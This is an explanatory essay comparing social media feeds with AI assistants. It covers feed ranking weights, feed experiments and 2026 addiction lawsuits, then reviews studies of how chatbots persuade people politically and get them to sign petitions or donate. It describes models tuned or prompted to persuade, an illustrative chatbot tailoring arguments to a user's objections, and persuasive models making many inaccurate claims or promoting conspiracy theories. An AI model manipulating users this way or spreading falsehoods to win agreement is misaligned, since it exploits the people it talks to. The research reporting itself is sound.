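# How the comparison with social media may understate the risks of conversational AI

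## How feeds and AI assistants work, and why they are compared

A social media feed is a stream of posts, mostly made by other people, that a platform selects and ranks for each user. An AI assistant is a general-purpose product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that writes its own replies in a conversation. People trying to predict how assistants will affect users often reason from the effects of feeds. Both technologies reached a large part of the world's population within a few years, and both adapt to the individual. Feeds are also old enough for researchers and courts to have examined their effects.

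People usually compare AI assistants to social media feeds as a warning. The warning may be too mild, because assistants can argue a point and answer objections, simulate a friendship, learn from user feedback to flatter, and make decisions on a user's behalf, none of which feeds could do. Other researchers think the comparison already exaggerates the danger. Much of this disagreement depends on whether assistants are compared with the harms people commonly attribute to feeds, which are large, or with the average effects measured in experiments, which are mostly small. Assistants could do more harm than those experiments found and still do far less than people commonly attribute to feeds.

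### How a feed ranks posts

Early feeds showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Most large platforms now rank posts instead. Their software collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, and estimates how likely this user is to like each one, share it, reply to it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the products, and sorts the posts by the total. For a user u and a post p,

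score(u, p) = w₁P₁(u, p) + w₂P₂(u, p) + … + wₙPₙ(u, p)

where Pₖ is the predicted probability that the user takes action k on the post, and wₖ is the weight on that action. The probabilities come from a statistical model trained on records of what this user and others did before. The weights are a business decision, and they mostly reward engagement, meaning measurable use such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits.

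Twitter, since renamed X, published weights of this kind in 2023 along with part of its source code. They included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, and −74 for a negative reaction such as muting the author. Here is how those four weights would order three posts, with invented probabilities for one user:

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Negative reaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
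| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0.05% | 0.343 |
| A news report | 5% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.076 |
| An angry political post | 6% | 3% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.574 |

The photo's score, for instance, is 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.02 × 13.5 − 0.0005 × 74. The heavy weight on replies puts the angry post first, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it as the photo and eight times as likely to react against it. The ranking favours anger even if nobody at the company intends it to. If the company cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 1, the angry post would score −0.176 and drop to last place.

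Real feeds show a similar tilt. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that participants would see on X under the ranked setting and under the chronological one. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes and 722 comments, compared with 2,781 and 145 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 27% of the chronological posts but only 11% of the ranked ones, while political activists and entertainment accounts supplied a larger share of the ranked posts.

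### How an assistant produces a reply

An assistant generates replies rather than choosing from a stock of posts. It is built on a language model, which its developers first train on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. After this stage, the model continues text fluently but converses poorly. Developers then turn it into a product through post-training, which shapes how it behaves towards users. People write or rate sample replies, and the training makes the model more likely to produce replies like those they wrote or rated highly. This often involves a reward model, a second model that scores replies in place of a human judge.

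The company that offers the product then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. These can set a tone, rule out a subject, or direct the assistant to recommend the company's own goods. Changing the prompt requires no retraining, so the company can alter how the assistant behaves for every user within minutes.

Memory also comes from software around the model, because the model itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next. This software stores notes about the user or searches earlier conversations, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input when a new conversation starts.

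When the user sends a message, the software joins the system prompt, any such notes, the conversation so far and the new message into a single text. The model writes the reply by extending this text piece by piece. The software repeats the process for the next message with that reply included, so the assistant can respond to an objection or return to something the user mentioned in passing ten minutes earlier. In some products the model can also produce a command, such as a web search or a purchase, which the software carries out before returning the result to the model. A system that takes actions for a user in this way is called an agent.

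A feed can show a user something suitable only if somebody has already posted it, and its information about the user comes mainly from clicks, pauses and replies. An assistant can write a new reply for one reader, in answer to what that reader has just said. Feeds are also more visible to outsiders. Thousands of people may see the same post, and some of them will dispute it in public. A reply in a private chat may never appear in the same words again, and a researcher who wants to study it must get it from the user or the company.

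Feeds and AI assistants overlap somewhat. Feeds now carry a good deal of AI-written material, and social media companies have built assistants into their apps. But the distinction between selecting posts and writing replies is still accurate enough for comparing them.

### The comparison as its proponents make it

In a 2024 essay on Schneier on Security, *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier named five attributes of social media that had harmed society and argued that AI shares all of them. Advertising pushed platforms to put engagement before everything else. The need to target advertisements led to surveillance. Virality rewarded outrage and falsehood, because people share what provokes them. Lock-in kept users on platforms they disliked, because their friends and photographs were there. Monopolisation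 followed, which left platforms free to treat users badly.

Four of the five attributes are features of a business, and they apply to any company that sells access to its users. Virality fits less well because a private conversation has no audience. Sanders and Schneier's discussion of virality is mostly about AI tools that make feeds worse by filling social media with cheaply produced falsehoods and fake personas. Their argument about lock-in already went beyond the comparison with social media. An assistant that knows the details of a person's life is hard to give up even if none of that person's friends use it, and harder still if the person has come to treat it as a friend or therapist.

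Sanders and Schneier also noted in the essay that researchers have long struggled to show when online advertisements work at all, and that Uber and Procter & Gamble cut their digital advertising by hundreds of millions of dollars and reported no loss of sales. If targeted advertising was weaker than its sellers claimed, then an AI assistant that is "as manipulative as social media" would be less manipulative than the phrase suggests.

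By late 2025, proponents were giving more weight to the differences. In UC Davis' *Considering the Dangers as Artificial Intelligence Gets Smarter, More Rapidly Adopted*, the communication scholar Martin Hilbert described how what companies get from an audience has progressed. Television advertisers paid for passive attention, as with a Super Bowl commercial. Social media advertisers pay for active engagement, which platforms secure by using what they know about each person. Chatbots offer one-to-one interaction that feels like talking with another person, and people naturally disclose more in it. The article also compared the speed of adoption, reporting that Facebook had 1.3 billion active users after ten years and ChatGPT had 800 million after three.

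Both statements argue mainly for acting sooner. Sanders and Schneier wanted antitrust enforcement, rules on data portability and limits on advertising before AI companies became entrenched. Drew Cingel, another communication researcher quoted by UC Davis, thought much of what is known about social media could apply to AI. The comparison can support early regulation without being exact, but it needs to be exact to predict how much harm to expect and what kind.

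### How the comparison could understate the risk

One possibility is that assistants have a larger effect per exposure. For example, a ten-minute conversation might move a person's opinion further than ten minutes of scrolling. This is the easiest claim to test, because researchers can measure both technologies against the same outcome in the same units. But the result is easy to overinterpret, because the total effect also depends on how many exposures people get. If assistants moved opinion five times as far per political message but delivered a tenth as many messages, their total effect would be half that of feeds.

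Assistants might also have effects that feeds don't have. For example, a feed can show someone an advertisement for a bad insurance policy, but an AI agent can buy the policy. The record of social media can't be used to estimate effects like this, and a person who relies on it may not look for them.

Finally, an effect might be harder to notice without being larger or newer. Sanders and Schneier gave the example of advertising. Many people have learned to scroll past the sponsored results on Google or Amazon, but a user who gets a product recommendation from a chatbot has little means of telling whether the product is a good answer or the developer was paid to recommend it. Knowing that they are dealing with a machine may not protect users much. Jingwen Zhang, who built chatbots that messaged people to encourage them to walk more, told UC Davis that some participants reported thinking they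 were texting with a real person, although she had told all of them that it was a chatbot. Researchers and regulators can also miss effects because private conversations leave no public trace.

Any one of these possibilities could be true without the others. For example, an operator could hide an argument in an unrelated conversation, where it might be very hard to notice but also very weak. A bad purchase by an agent could be a new kind of harm and still be easy to see on the next bank statement.

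### What experiments on feeds have found

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest experiments on the two platforms around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random half of their consenting participants from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. The study included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes, polarisation and knowledge of politics did not detectably change. In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle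 and colleagues reduced the content that about 23,000 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests why such results may mislead. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. The researchers recruited active US users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two settings, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 completed the final survey. About 76% had previously used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both turning ranking on and turning it off.

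Turning ranking off changed none of the political attitudes measured, which agrees with the Meta results, but turning it on changed some of them. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Their engagement also rose. Party allegiance and affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one) did not change.

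Most studies report effects in percentage points (pp) or standard deviations (SD), and the figure on the Trump investigations can illustrate both. About 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed held the view, compared with about 25.2% of those who switched. The difference between two percentages is measured in percentage points, and here it is 5.5 after rounding. On a scale from 0 to 100, one step is also a percentage point. An effect in standard deviations is the difference between groups divided by the normal spread of the outcome, so that studies that asked different questions can be compared. When about a fifth of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the spread is roughly 0.40, so a difference of 0.055 is about 0.14 SD. Gauthier and colleagues' own standardised estimate is lower, at 0.08 SD; it combines all their questions on the investigations and adjusts for differences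 between participants. Their estimate across all questions on policy and current events is 0.12 SD, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

The ranked feed introduced people to new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and they followed some of them. Followed accounts continue to appear in a chronological feed, which explains why turning ranking on mattered and turning it off did not. Gauthier and colleagues found that, at the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in participants' chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched to ranking than for those who had not. Switching off ranking after years of use does not undo the follows it led to.

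This explanation is plausible but not proven. About 1,200 people in the final sample, a minority, had chosen the chronological feed, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the survey missed, such as wanting more control. The effects also came mostly from Republicans and independents, and the study covered only one platform during one summer.

In a further experiment on X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of changing the ranking itself. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 users had a browser extension that moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down their feeds. Users' feelings towards the opposing party became about 2 points colder on a scale from 0 to 100 when they saw more of these posts, and about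 2 points warmer when they saw fewer. Unlike the Meta studies, this experiment targeted a specific kind of content, and affective polarisation changed within days. The effect was small, and the study does not establish how long it lasts.

The best evidence on mood comes from experiments that paid people to stop using social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had Facebook users deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Subjective wellbeing improved by 0.09 SD, while political polarisation and knowledge of the news both fell. A much larger study of the 2020 election, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), by Allcott and other researchers, compared six weeks of deactivation with one week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD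 for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. These improvements are real but small, since 0.06 SD moves a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. Switching between feed settings on X had no significant effect on wellbeing in either direction.

The baseline for comparison is social media's measured effect on adults, which averages around a tenth of a standard deviation or less for mood and current political opinions. There is usually no measured effect on party loyalty.

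### What such experiments cannot detect

An average effect can hide rare but severe harm. If a product severely harmed one user in 10,000, an experiment with 5,000 users would probably include no cases, and researchers could not distinguish a single case from chance. Most of these studies enrolled adults, whereas the most serious accusations against social media concern children. The studies also lasted only weeks or months, so they could not detect effects that build up over adolescence.

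Experiments on individuals also hold society constant. A person who leaves Instagram for six weeks still lives among friends who are on it, reads newspapers whose editors watch it, and votes for politicians who campaign on it. If feeds changed how journalists write or how teenagers socialise, both the treatment and control groups live with that change, so comparing them doesn't detect it. The platform may also change during a study because, as Gauthier and colleagues point out, companies can modify their algorithms at any time without telling researchers.

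All of these limits apply equally to experiments on assistants, so a small effect in a trial of a chatbot or a feed does not show that the product is harmless. But the limits do not justify assuming that it causes whatever harm one already suspected.

### The court cases over addictive design

US courts have considered a different question, whether the design of platforms harmed particular young people. Federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have challenged the platforms' design, including features that keep children scrolling.

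In March 2026, the first Los Angeles jury to decide such a claim found Meta and Google's YouTube responsible for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026). Two teenagers brought a second case in Los Angeles, but it produced no verdict. Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled, and Snap did the same on 2 November, after jury selection had begun (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

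The largest sum came from a case brought by US states. In August 2026, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay them up to roughly $17 billion over ten years. The guaranteed minimum is $12.2 billion, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026), and the rest depends on whether TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms. The judge has approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. For users under 18, the deal sets a default limit of two hours a day, blocks use from midnight to 6 a.m. by default and hides like counts, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). It also gives them the option of a feed without personalised ranking. If the finding from X carries over to teenagers, that option may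 do more for those who join later than for those whose lists of accounts have already been shaped by years of ranking.

Many claims are still open. In August, a federal appeals court ruled that suits against Meta, Google, TikTok and others could go ahead, according to NBC News' *Tech companies to face thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction* (2026). About 1,200 school districts have also sued. The first test case from these districts, brought by Breathitt County, Kentucky, ended in settlements in May, Fortune (2026) reported. The next, from Tucson, Arizona, was scheduled for January 2027, according to the Daily Journal. Alabama's suit against TikTok was due before a jury in the autumn and would be the first US trial against the company, according to Claims Journal's *First US Trial Against TikTok* (2026).

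The cases need careful handling as evidence about harm, because a verdict decides what happened to one person, on the civil standard of proof and subject to appeal, and a company may settle for reasons that have little to do with whether the claim is true. But the trials have produced testimony that no field experiment could. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the Oakland jury that the company had designed its products around how often and how long people used them, even at the expense of their mental wellbeing. That testimony is compatible with the small average effects in the deactivation studies, because a design can seriously harm some children while barely changing the mood of the typical adult.

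## How conversation persuades, and by how much

An advertisement or a post makes the same case to everyone, and a user whose worry it doesn't address still has that worry after reading it. An assistant can find out what the worry is and argue against it.

Suppose an operator has told a model to win support for charging drivers by the mile. The model is talking to a woman who rates her agreement with the idea at 25 out of 100. She explains that her village has no bus and that she drives forty miles a day. The model replies that rural roads could carry a lower rate, that the charge would replace fuel duty, and that people with older cars, which burn more fuel, might pay less. She answers that no government gives up a tax once it has one. Her objection is now about trust instead of money, so the model stops discussing costs, agrees that she has reason to be wary, and describes a law that would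 end fuel duty on the day the charge began.

An advertisement for the same policy would probably have opened with traffic jams or air quality, which she never mentioned. But the conversation also took much more of her time than an advertisement would, and gave her many more arguments. If she changed her mind, the reason could be how well the arguments fit her concerns or how many she heard. Most experiments measure the two effects together. They also mostly test overt persuasion, in which the conversation is openly an attempt to change the user's mind on a set topic.

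### Conversations compared with fixed messages

The largest set of experiments appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations averaged seven rounds and nine minutes. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

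Accounts of this work report either about 77,000 participants or about 42,000. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) used the larger figure in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. It is the sum of the samples from three experiments, which had 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants, and many people took part in more than one. Counting each account on the recruitment site Prolific only once gives 42,357 individuals. There were about 91,000 conversations, because some participants had two in the same experiment.

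To measure what conversation added, the researchers gave some participants a 200-word message written by the same model instead. Messages from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 percentage points, and conversations with it moved them by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, messages moved opinions by 6.9 points and conversations by 3.6 points more. For both models, conversation increased the effect by about half.

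The back-and-forth may not explain even that gain, since nine minutes of chat contain far more argument than 200 words. Argyle, Busby and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of interaction on controversial American issues in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). Messages that got people to think an issue through were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their studies were smaller and could have missed a difference of three points, but the result gives some reason to doubt that answering objections is the main source of the advantage.

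The more practical comparison is with the advertising that campaigns already buy. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, recruited 12,988 people in August 2025. Some chatted with a model that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, while others watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate making the case. The chats raised the share in favour by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. On a second issue, opposing a higher minimum wage, the chats moved 13.6% of people and a campaign advertisement about 5.9%. The advertisement's figure is weaker evidence because a technical fault left that video blank, so the researchers adjusted a result from an earlier study instead. Both comparisons count people who changed sides, so they can't be compared directly with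 shifts on a scale from 0 to 100.

The chatbots in that experiment typically wrote 614 words, and participants typed 68. Most people would need several times as long to read and write that much as to watch the video, so the conversations were not clearly more persuasive per minute, even though they were more persuasive per exposure.

### Why some models persuade better than others

Larger models are only modestly more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes identical post-training, each tenfold increase in training computation moved opinions by about 1.8 points more. Among commercial models, whose developers each use their own post-training methods, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two were the same size. xAI's Grok-3, trained with an estimated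 twelve times as much computation, moved them by 9.1. OpenAI's changes to post-training between the two versions therefore increased persuasiveness more than the researchers would expect from using 100 times the training computation, and nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to make the model more persuasive.

They also tried post-training models specifically to persuade. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues made no detectable difference. A reward model, trained on some 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the user's opinion, worked better. For each reply, the software generated at least a dozen candidates and sent the user the one the reward model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the open models' baseline of 7.3, and it made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.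 Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike for the choice to matter much.

The method closely resembles how a social media feed ranks posts, except that the system wrote its own candidate messages and scored them by how much they were predicted to change a person's mind instead of by clicks and replies.

Instructions mattered about as much as training. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight prompts, including a basic one that only told them to be as persuasive as possible. A prompt to supply facts and evidence did best, at 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views at length before arguing, did worse than the basic prompt. Both have a good record among human campaigners.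 Models may be bad at these techniques, or people may not like them coming from a machine.

Persuasiveness also varies by developer. Across two experiments, Chen and colleagues found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 generally the least, with OpenAI's and Google's models in between. In the second experiment, from November 2025, conversations about the minimum wage moved 16.7% of people with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14.5% with GPT-5, 13.6% with Gemini 3 and 10.7% with Grok 4. The order was the same on immigration, though those estimates were much less precise. The models almost never refused, but in one conversation Claude declined to argue for a side and set out both. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the ranking is less useful than the finding that the choice of model can raise the effect by half.

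### Candidates that voters already know

People may have had only loose opinions on many of the 707 issues, so presidential candidates are a harder test. Lin and colleagues (Nature, December 2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two main candidates in three national elections. Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) reports that more than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a scale from 0 to 100. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, although Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* puts this shift at 2.3 points.

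David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the shift among American voters was "not a huge effect", though the pro-Harris shift was about four times what earlier experiments had found for political advertisements. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points, which Rand told Waldron was "shockingly large". The conversations took place in the last week before the Canadian vote and the last two weeks before the Polish one, when one might expect opinions to have settled.

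Familiarity may explain the difference. Earlier experiments with human campaigns found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less well, and by 2024 most Americans had spent nine years forming a view of Donald Trump. The larger effect of the pro-Harris chatbot also fits this explanation, since she had entered the race only that summer. But the study covered only three elections, which differed in many other ways. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that shifts again reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

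### AI against trained human persuaders

Even if conversation is itself persuasive, people could already argue in the replies on social media, so AI adds something new only if it argues better or far more cheaply than they do. Older evidence suggested AI did not argue better. A 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, as summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 people and found that AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI did worse at changing what people intended to do. Most of those systems were far weaker than current models, so the pooled result is now mainly of historical interest.

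Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, put newer models up against progressively better humans. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three, the topic was one of ten British policy questions, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Pooled over these three experiments, the AI models moved opinions about 13 points further than the control conversation did. No group of humans came close:

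| Persuaders | Who they were | Shift (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 people, representative of the UK | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
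| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after two four-hour sessions | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the ten issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research each, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 as well as a bonus for every conversation. Their 4.6-point deficit comes from an analysis that pools the AI results of three experiments. In the experiment they competed in, the deficit was 6.0 points, which is the right figure to compare with the 4.1 points that remained after coaching.

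The researchers coached the debaters with a tool that showed how much each of their past conversations had shifted the other person and what the AI would have written at any point in it. The debaters could also practise against the AI. Afterwards they used about 50% more claims per conversation, but their results improved by 1.0 point, which was within the range of chance. Even the best debater had an estimated effect after coaching that was 4 points below the AI's.

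Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies did close the gap. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers then held one group of AI conversations to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

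The tie narrows what the experiments can show about superhuman persuasion. At human speed, the AI argued about as well as some of the world's best-prepared debaters, and its lead came from writing five times as much. The setting also favoured the AI. Debaters could not paste in prepared text or begin typing until the other person had replied, so they managed only about 34 words a minute. People speak several times faster than that, so the result may not hold for a phone call or a conversation at the door. The debaters were also strangers to the people they were persuading, and friends may be more effective. Still, the conditions are similar to written arguments on social media, where almost nobody has a champion debater's skill or the patience to write to each stranger for a quarter of an hour.

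### Is it the amount of information?

Both teams led by Hackenburg concluded that AI persuades mainly by making many claims that a listener could in principle check. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect between experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models. In the contest with human experts, the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted nearly 90% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, there was no significant difference between human and AI persuaders.

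Several other explanations for the AI's lead fit the evidence poorly. Participants did not know whether they were talking to an expert or the AI, so deference to a machine that seems authoritative is unlikely to explain it. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people learned fell by nearly 12 points, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about 6 or 7. This suggests that the AI's advantage did not come mainly from being better company. The slowed-down version had almost as many exchanges, so the lead did not come from keeping people talking for longer. The AI also used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, which rules out confident wording.

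Length is harder to rule out. A model that makes more claims usually writes more text, and limiting the AI's replies reduced both. When the researchers put the number of claims and the number of words into the same statistical model, the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion. But this is a correlation, and it is hard to separate the effects of two things that mostly rise together. The speed of the replies also changed, and people facing a long, instant reply may have less chance to think of counterarguments. Even if the number of claims is what matters, it isn't clear why. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a given person finds convincing, or it might just give the impression of a strong case.

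Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly by forbidding the model to use them. The model's persuasive effect then fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, as Science in Poland reported. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation generally, so the missing facts may not explain the whole drop.

Their own experiments are the main evidence against the information account. They reused the information prompt that had done best in the 2025 study and found no overall benefit. The prompt appeared to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the effect was 20.3 points, compared with 17.4 under a plain prompt, but that difference is well within the margin of error. With GPT-5 the effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. The models did follow the instruction, citing more sources and statistics. The researchers also had another model rate 4,790 of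 the conversations for ten strategies. Heavy use of sources and numbers showed no relationship with how far people's opinions moved. The strategy most closely associated with a change of opinion was suggesting an action, such as signing a petition.

The causation in that last result could easily be reversed, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to somebody who has started to agree with it. A rating from 1 to 5 for the use of evidence is also a cruder measure than a count of claims. But the prompt's failure is harder to dismiss because it came from a randomised comparison. The volume of information remains the best explanation for why AI is more persuasive than slower human typists and why a conversation is more persuasive than a short message. It explains the differences between recent models less well, and telling a model to use more facts does not reliably make it more persuasive.

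### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

If models persuade through the number of claims they make, it may matter little whether those claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. The checking model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But accuracy fell with most of the changes that made models more persuasive. The later GPT-4o was more persuasive than its predecessor, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower. Using the reward model to choose replies lowered the open models' share by about 2 points.

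The information prompt caused the clearest drop in accuracy. Under other prompts, the later GPT-4o made fewer than 10 claims per conversation, of which 78% were accurate. When told to use information, it made more than 25, of which 62% were accurate. Users therefore received about twice as many true claims and more than four times as many false ones. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Rand attributes this to the model having to keep producing facts, so that it "eventually" runs out of good ones.

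To estimate the worst case, the researchers selected the conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, its training and its instructions. These moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of which were inaccurate, in the average conversation.

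Lying did not appear to be what made these conversations persuasive. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information in a separate test, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Falsehood looks more like a by-product of making many claims, which is somewhat reassuring, because an operator who wanted to persuade honestly would not have to give up much persuasiveness. But users provide little check on false claims. In the later experiments with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no bearing on whether people thought their partner had lied, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

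In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents, even though the researchers had told every model to stick to facts. Waldron notes that groups of laypeople balanced by party agreed with this assessment. Studies of social media have found a similar imbalance in what users share, and the models may have acquired it from their training text.

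The same ability can also correct errors. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that dialogues with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Like the advertisement for road charging, a fixed correction has trouble because people may hold the same belief for different reasons. A conversation can address whatever evidence the person brings up. Waldron reports that Rand, Pennycook and others later showed that the dialogues still worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert. The arguments therefore seem to have mattered more than any special trust in machines. But Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also talk people into believing conspiracy theories. An operator can choose either use by changing the system prompt.

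### From opinions to actions

People may report a new opinion to a researcher without acting on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether people signed real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. In two experiments with 14,779 participants in total, signing rose after a conversation of about seven minutes by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second, compared with a control group that had talked to an AI about something neutral.

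Effects on money and effort were smaller. In the first experiment, people gave about 8p more of a bonus payment to the organisation. They also clicked slightly more in a tedious task that earned the organisation donations, but this result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not tend to produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18, which is also indistinguishable from zero. The prompt to supply information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but had the smallest effect on signatures, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies had the largest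 effect on signatures, at 23.7 points.

These correlations compare versions of the AI rather than individuals, so they don't show that changing someone's mind has no effect on what that person does. They also rest on few data points, and the eight strategies produced such similar numbers of signatures that a real relationship could have gone undetected. But another finding also suggests that getting sympathisers to act is different from winning over opponents. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. An experiment that measures only opinions will miss this effect on action.

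In the final experiment comparing AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The AI persuaded more people to give something, but most of the difference came from larger gifts. Its instructions were to explain what a donation would achieve in practice, which is a kind of information, though about the effect of giving rather than the merits of the cause.

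Threefold is a large margin over professionals with years of experience of the same charity. However, canvassers usually work in person, and typing kept them from using many of their skills. Participants were also deciding what to do with a small windfall from the study, which is a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly payment. Signing a petition also asks little of people. Neither result shows that a conversation could get people to vote differently or to give up something they would miss.

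### How long the effects last

Most of the persuasive effect fades, but more slowly than one might expect after a chat with a stranger. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. For the American election, Vargiu and Nai estimate that about a third remained after a similar period.

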